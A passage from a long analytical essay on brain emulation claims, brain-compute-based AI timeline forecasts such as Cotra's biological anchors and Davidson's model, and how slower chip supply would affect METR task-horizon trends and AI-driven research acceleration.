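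In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, then appeared to confirm on X that Eon had uploaded a fly.

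Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon, where Shiu now works, connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual fly body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events such as contact with sugar or virtual dust into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It then updates the brain, reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and moves the body accordingly.

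Those few neurons only send commands such as turn, speed up or groom. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The simulated fly also has a visual system, but what it sees barely affects what it does. It can't learn, and it has no hunger or other internal states.

Many neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could control the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

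Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with an experiment. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the team connected a simulated worm brain to a fly's body and trained the two together until they moved like a fly. Worm brains did not evolve to control six legs, so the training must have supplied the skill. A reviewer of the team's paper, *The digital sphinx*, called the exercise a "reduction-to-triviality" of Eon's claim.

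The sphinx shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence for a brain model when trained software controls the legs. It doesn't undermine the tests that Shiu and colleagues ran on living flies. Eon could answer this objection by shuffling the connections in its model and checking whether the behaviour persists, but its account reports no such test.

A newer map fills one of the gaps. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord, with about 166,000 neurons in total. The map was already public in 2025, and in 2026 it prompted many popular demonstrations, including a fly brain that seemed to play the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned only one song and made little use of what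 it saw. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, has called for agreed standards for judging such claims.

### From fly to mouse to human

Larger brains need far more scanning. The table extends figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, for a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction and a current microscope that scans with 91 beams at once.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
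| Neurons | 139,255 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume (mm³) | 0.04 | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Raw images (terabytes) | 80 | 1 million | 2.4 billion |
| Scanning time with one microscope | 2.3 days | 79 years | 190,000 years |
| Cost at $100 a neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

Images of a mouse brain would take up 12,500 times as much space as those of a fly brain, and images of a human brain would take up 2,400 times as much as those of a mouse brain. Uncompressed, the human images would fill about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would bring a human brain down to about 19 million terabytes, so storage is expensive but manageable. Scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 19,000 of these microscopes, and advanced microscopes cost between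 $0.5 million and $10 million each.

Recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the first worm connectome. Mouse neurons can be much harder to map. Correcting the local branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex has taken about 40 hours. However, most mouse neurons are in the cerebellum, where the typical cell is small and simple. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of $1 billion or more to correct the map of a whole mouse brain.

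AI is quickly reducing this cost. In 2025 a system called PATHFINDER made correction 84 times faster on high-quality images of mouse tissue. If that speedup held for the whole brain, correction would cost about $12 million instead of $1 billion, and microscopes would become the larger expense.

Computing power is the smallest obstacle to simulating a mouse brain. With simple neuron models, the simulation needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single leading GPU is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven of them, and the links between them might slow it down. A Chinese team has already simulated a human brain's 86 billion neurons, using simple models on about 14,000 GPUs, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team had to generate the connections statistically from brain scans because nobody has mapped the real ones.

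### The missing recordings

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how they behave. To model that behavior, researchers also need recordings from living brains, which lag far behind the maps. Researchers have recorded at most about half of a worm's neurons at once and 80% of a young zebrafish's, at around one image a second. Some of the fish's neurons fire about 100 times faster than that.

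In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once, or 1.4% of the brain, at two images a second. Brain tissue scatters light, which limits this imaging to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In people, a probe inserted during surgery records about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

They suggest learning how structure relates to behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using the result to fill in models of larger brains. There is some evidence that this could work. In the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Newer microscopy methods that swell the tissue before imaging can also identify the proteins in each synapse, which electron microscopes mostly can't do.

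Research on the worm *C. elegans* gives reason for caution. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Models can now reproduce a few of its behaviours, such as zigzag crawling, but none comes close to the full range. One team stimulated individual neurons and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because some chemical messages travel outside the synapses. After four decades with the diagram, researchers still have no faithful emulation of the simplest brain they study closely, so the neuron models, and the recordings they are based on, will probably take longest.

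### Dates

Eon is the most optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which means by early 2028. Finishing a scan of a mouse brain by then would require more than 60 of the 91-beam microscopes to start now, and only a handful of facilities in the world have several such machines. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. Eon could release a model based on partial data sooner, but it wouldn't be a copy of a mouse's brain.

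Sceptics mostly dispute such claims without offering a date of their own. A crude estimate can be made from the largest complete connectome, which grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to 139,255 in 2024, doubling every 4.3 years. At that pace, researchers would finish a mouse connectome around 2063 and a human one after 2100. These dates rest on only two data points and are probably too late, since AI has made tracing far cheaper. But they cover only the maps, and working models would take longer.

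AI built without copying brains is far ahead of brain emulation and improving much faster. Zheng and colleagues released their images of the fly brain in 2018, a year before OpenAI released GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. By the time the finished map appeared in 2024, language models could write working software. Researchers could use the simulated fly brain to predict which neurons make the fly extend its proboscis.

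Tomasik's scenario, in which brain emulation arrives before AI that engineers build from scratch, now looks very unlikely. If anyone emulates a human brain this century, they will probably rely on much more advanced AI than today's to trace the neurons and fit the models.

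## Dating AI by the computing power of the brain

Measurements of the brain can matter to a forecast even if nobody ever copies a brain. A forecaster can estimate how much computation a brain does, then extend the trend in computer prices to find the year when a machine that powerful becomes affordable. The forecaster assumes that engineers with such a machine will find a program that makes good use of it.

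### From neurons to operations per second

Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, because he built robots and had written vision programs that do a similar job. A retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second

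The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for it, so the check is loose.

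The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's target of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach the target in the 2020s.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as his lower estimate. For the upper one he counted every signal that crosses a synapse:

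10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, so 10¹⁴ was about six doublings away and 10¹⁷ about sixteen. Assuming speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

These hardware forecasts were good. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom cited a supercomputer that ran at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Japan's Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. By then a GPU that cost about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so Moravec's date was about right too.

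On software, Bostrom reported in 2005 that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough to imitate them by about 2012. He also thought backpropagation scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but AlexNet, the breakthrough of 2012, learned by backpropagation.

### Carlsmith's estimate

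Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, summarised a much longer investigation for a grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on counting how often a spike arrives at a synapse:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

A simple model of a synapse needs about 1 FLOP each time a signal arrives. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case real synapses are more complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for all the brain's synapses. He also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which gives the same range for 10¹¹ neurons. Bostrom's upper figure is at the top of this range mainly because he assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second, at least 100 times the average rate that Carlsmith finds plausible.

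Carlsmith trusted the retina less than Moravec did, because it does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though they may do far more arithmetic than the job requires. Extrapolating from the retina to the brain is also uncertain, because the brain is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up the networks' requirements by this range gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

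He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would be enough, and less might also work, just as someone may be able to build a bridge with fewer bricks than an existing one contains.

An H100 does around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with its matrix units, so by Carlsmith's best guess a single chip does arithmetic fast enough to run a human-level mind. It has far too little memory to store one byte per synapse, which would take at least 100,000 GB. Someone would also have to create the program, which in machine learning takes far more compute than running it.

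### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the compute needed for training in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which the report defines as a model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train one.

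She used six estimates of how much compute "trained" the human brain, and called them anchors. The table follows a summary by Epoch AI. The compute figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's calculation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
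| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the three horizon anchors, the calculation is roughly

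training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

The first term comes from estimates of the brain's speed, such as Carlsmith's. The last term depends on the number of weights, because larger networks need more data. The middle term, the horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but a business plan may take months to succeed or fail. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

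The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a very wasteful training run. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny nematode worm. A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds) works out to about 3,000 FLOP/s per creature.

Cotra then projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it fell a million-fold. After a rapid rise until 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these rates make effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year after 2025.

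For example, the medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 powers of ten above the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. If training compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, a developer would reach the anchor in 29 years, by 2049. Cotra's full calculation, with all the anchors and limits, gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In 2022 she revised it to 2040.

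### A lifetime of learning

The lifetime anchor is the only one that real training runs have come near. In its plainest form, it multiplies Carlsmith's best guess by 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Google's language model PaLM passed the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training. By June 2025, more than 30 models had used over 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Longterm Wiki. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the lifetime figure.

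Matching the computation of a lifetime of brain activity was clearly not enough to make PaLM about as capable as an adult. Current training methods get much less from each unit of experience than a brain does, as the comparison between Llama 3 and a child showed.

Cotra had allowed for some of this. Her starting figure for the anchor was about 10²⁷, and she raised the median to 10²⁸, partly because engineered things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also argued that a lower figure would have implied a substantial chance that models that already existed were transformative.

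Grok 4's training used a twentieth of the anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP, but with better algorithms than those of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to Grok 4's release in 2025, the training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the anchor. If efficiency doubled only every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, the training was still below the anchor. Even the higher figure is about 800 times smaller than the short-horizon anchor, so training runs have not yet tested the anchors that have most of the weight in Cotra's forecast.

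### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 1990s, rejects forecasts based on the brain's computing power. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that once computers get 20 watts of power, they will achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. Brains and chips use energy too differently for that comparison to mean anything. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either turns computation into thought.

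In his account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed early, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

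Yudkowsky also thinks these estimates predictably overstate the computing power AI will need. Forecasters base them on the most efficient method known today, but knowledge mostly accumulates, so by 2050 researchers will probably have found a method that needs less computation. He remembers dismissing an estimate from around 2006, based on the calculations done by evolution, because it assumed that nobody would ever find a better method than repeating evolution.

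Cotra included algorithmic progress in her forecast, but Yudkowsky thought the rate she assumed was far too slow. That rate implied that researchers could have matched GPT-2 using only methods from before the transformer and about twice the compute. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support his doubt, as they suggest that the older methods would have needed tens of times as much.

One reply is that the method was never meant to pinpoint a date. Epoch AI describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force approach, so the year when it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound", since a cleverer method could succeed sooner. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, stressed on his blog Cold Takes that some of Cotra's conclusions depend on fewer assumptions, such as that models comparable in size to the human brain were likely within a decade or so, and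 that even some of the most expensive anchors would probably become affordable this century.

This defence of the calculation is fair, but it gives up much of what people wanted from it. A loose upper bound of 2050 doesn't tell a government whether to prepare for 2027 or 2045. Yudkowsky offered little in its place and gave few dates himself, though according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he had once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

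### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares the Bio Anchors forecast with later data. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's figures. Effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the predicted 3.6.

Cotra's largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but by these figures their efficiency tripled annually. Her main source was a study in which researchers retrained six image-recognition networks, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched AlexNet's performance. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for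 a narrow test but nobody could yet measure progress toward such a model.

But matching AlexNet was an easy goal by 2019, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited this at the time as a reason to distrust the forecast.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close for the years up to 2025, although she didn't account for companies also training for longer. Her forecast for later years looks less accurate. She expected spending growth to slow to about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put it at about 3.5 times a year in 2026.

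If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, covering the 11.5 powers of ten between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor takes 11 years instead of 29, which moves the date from 2049 to 2031. The growth rate matters more than the choice of anchor. Switching from the medium to the short horizon divides the required compute by 300, but brings the date forward by six years at the slower rate and by less than two and a half years at the faster one.

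Astral Codex Ten goes further and considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take a person a few seconds and they still aren't AGI. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a trained model can do with the horizon in Cotra's model, which is the time it takes to get feedback during training. Language models train mostly at the shortest horizon, yet they can now complete tasks that take a person hours. This suggests that short-horizon training teaches models to do longer tasks than Cotra expected, although reinforcement learning on long answers also contributes.

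Other forecasters expected slower progress than Cotra did. The organisers of a tournament on existential risks asked superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, to forecast hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, putting their median forecasts into Cotra's model gave a date of around 2090.

The retrospective judges Yudkowsky's objection partly right. He had expected some new approach that couldn't be expressed as a gain in efficiency, and none had appeared by early 2026. Forecasters count even mixture-of-experts models, which he used in 2021 to illustrate how a new technique might cut costs, as a gain in efficiency. He doubted these models would lead anywhere, but DeepSeek and others now rely on them. He had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until 2050, researchers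 would find faster ones first. His conclusion that 2050 was too late now looks right, even though progress came mostly from existing methods.

Nobody knows yet whether the anchors are right, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. The corrected date agrees with what many people now expect, but that doesn't make the brain comparison a success. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is itself disputed, and the model's answer depends heavily on the growth rate, which can change the date from 2049 to 2031.

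Some forecasters have since based their estimates on measurements of AI instead of the brain. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons, the length of software tasks that models can complete, to estimate the effective compute required. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its forecasters gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the arrival of an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers combined.

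### Davidson's model of research spending

In Cotra's model, chips get cheaper on schedule even if every chip laboratory closes. Tom Davidson removed this assumption in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He kept her estimates of how much compute AGI requires and split effective compute into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

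Software here means the efficiency of algorithms. In Davidson's model, research improves both software and chips, and each improvement takes more research than the last. Suppose efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. If researchers have worked at a constant pace for ten years, the next doubling takes ten more years and the one after that takes twenty. But if annual research doubles every two years, efficiency also doubles about every two years. A steady past trend may therefore depend on growing research budgets, and it will slow down if they stop growing.

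AI can also do part of the research. The tasks it can't do become a bottleneck, like the ovens in the bakery example. If AI took over half of the tasks at no cost and people moved to the other half, research would go about twice as fast, however good the AI was at its half. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks. This speeds up progress in software and chips and raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

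Davidson used the model mainly to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of mental work, by economic value, and AI that could automate all of it. His best guess was that the second would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
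| Simple estimate without automation | 8 |
| Human research and investment modelled in detail, without automation | 12 |
| The same with automation | 5 |
| Median when all the inputs vary | 3 |

Automation shortens the estimated gap the most, from 12 years to 5. The median is lower still, partly because the gap can't be very large if AGI turns out to be easy to train, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. There is a 10% chance that the gap is less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance that it is more than 12.5.

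Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model, even though both models use the same compute requirements. The difference comes from automation, a higher limit on spending, and the possibility of running trained AI systems on huge amounts of compute. Davidson's model has no separate input for data, although better data probably explains much of the recent gain in efficiency. It also ignores delays in putting new AI systems to use.

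Davidson modelled the causes of progress but still started with growth rates that were too low. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030, a larger shift than all of Davidson's changes to Cotra's method had produced.

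## What a slowdown in chip supply would do to AI forecasts

Cotra's and Davidson's dates depend heavily on how fast effective compute grows. Part of that growth comes from frontier training compute, which is still growing 5x a year but can't keep that pace. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023.

### How long training can outgrow chip sales

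If training compute grows 5x a year, chip supply grows 2.5x, and training runs stay the same length, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips must double each year. If that share is 1% today, it would reach 10% in a little over three years and 100% in under seven. No developer will get that far, because other companies want chips too, and a developer also needs chips for experiments and for its users. Longer runs would postpone the limit, but a run that lasts for years produces a model built with outdated methods. Growth in training compute must therefore eventually slow to about the growth rate of chip supply.

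Growth in chip supply could slow too. The computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, and the rest of the growth comes from buyers spending about 1.7 times as much each year. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold would grow only 1.49-fold a year.

Power and construction also limit the pace, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in about 14 months, so developers who want the computing power used for training to keep growing 5-fold a year will have to link more sites.

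Memory chips, which AI chips need to work, have also been scarce in 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has pointed out that chip shortages limit research as well as products.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

To turn slower compute growth into a delay, a forecaster needs a measure of ability with a clear trend. The usual choice is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to complete self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

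chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and models usually finish several times faster. The people whom METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire rather than for someone who already knows the project.

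METR originally found that the horizon doubled every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models now reach a horizon of 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

Measurements for tasks this long are imprecise. When METR (2026) extended its earlier task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

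Everyday research is harder for AI than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed by themselves rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these few figures gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which means the horizon doubled every five months.

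The gap is wider at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI reaches that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, less than a thirtieth of the length implied by benchmark scores. A forecast of when AI will complete one-month tasks on METR's scale therefore does not show when it will be able to do a month of a researcher's job.

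### From compute growth to longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's trend. They start by assuming that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, with A for algorithmic efficiency and C for training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

They then need a rule for how fast algorithms improve. Economists describe the production of ideas with an equation that Whitfill and colleagues adapt by making experimental compute E the input:

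dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is the improvement in A per year, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As in Davidson's model, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the growth rate would keep falling if E stayed fixed. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Writing g for a growth rate, this means

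β × g(A) = λ × g(E), so g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. At that value, algorithmic efficiency grows almost as fast as experimental compute.

The last step concerns F. Whitfill and colleagues observe that the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this can happen only if F is a power law, so that Y is proportional to (A × C)^γ for some constant γ. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the horizon's growth rate is

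g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of the final g is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

This conclusion depends largely on the second equation, in which chips are the only input to research, so AI can't speed up its own development with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute too, with OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. In that version, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

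### The test on Llama and Qwen

Two steady trends aren't enough to establish that one causes the other, since spending and staff also grew over the same years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If F is a power law, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

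The points came fairly close to this over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation. Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The slope γ was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

The evidence covers only two model families, and the researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. It supports the link between training compute and the horizon but doesn't test the claim that research progress depends on experimental compute.

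### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues modeled a slowdown using OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In this scenario, models would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. One-week tasks at the same reliability would be delayed by two years, and one-month tasks at 80% reliability by seven. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years.

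Those dates assume the old 7-month doubling time, so they now look late. Applying the same rule to METR's November figures gives new dates. A working month is about 167 hours, 6.2 times the current 27 hours, so reaching it takes 2.6 doublings. The table assumes that the 3.6-month doubling time corresponds to compute growing fivefold each year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon (months) | Time from 27 to 167 hours (months) |
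|---|---|---|
| 5 times (current trend in training) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| 2.5 times (current trend in chip sales) | 6.3 | 17 |
| 2.2 times (growth rate halved) | 7.2 | 19 |
| 1.49 times (spending on chips stays flat) | 14.5 | 38 |

If the growth rate halves, compute takes twice as long to double, so it grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year (the square root of 5) instead of 5.

A shortage that started now would probably not delay this milestone as much as the table implies. The largest data centres that will open in 2027 are already under construction, and developers can still take a larger share of the world's chips. The shortage would mainly delay later milestones, such as completing tasks that take a person a year.

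### Did compute growth speed up in 2026?

If each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of compute, then cutting the doubling time from 7 to 3.6 months should have required compute to grow about 23-fold a year instead of fivefold. Epoch AI still finds that training compute grows fivefold a year, so something else must have changed.

Reasoning models are one possible explanation for the recent speedup in AI progress. Epoch AI found that several measures of ability began to rise faster around September 2024, when the first of these models appeared. Its general index of capabilities has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The reinforcement learning behind these models works best when a program can check the answers, as it can for most of METR's tasks.

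This explanation still involves compute. A developer can expand reinforcement learning much faster than its total compute budget as long as reinforcement learning is a small part of that budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The essay estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year. METR's November figure is the same, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

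AI's help with research is another candidate. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

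Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Experimental compute may also have grown faster, and ruling out training compute doesn't settle that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

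software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of that doubling. Attributing 45% of METR's 80% to compute would leave about 44% for AI's own contribution, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

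How much a chip shortage would slow progress depends on which explanation is right. If extra experiments or a larger share of compute for reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, progress still depends on chips, and a shortage could slow it about as much as Whitfill and colleagues expect. If AI is taking over researchers' work, a shortage matters less. In the version of their model that includes researchers, if AI makes the effective research staff grow tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, halving compute growth from its current rate slows the horizon's growth by about 30%. The delays in the table are therefore closer to an upper estimate if AI is doing much of the research, though flattening returns would lengthen them.

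### Multiplying the odds of each step

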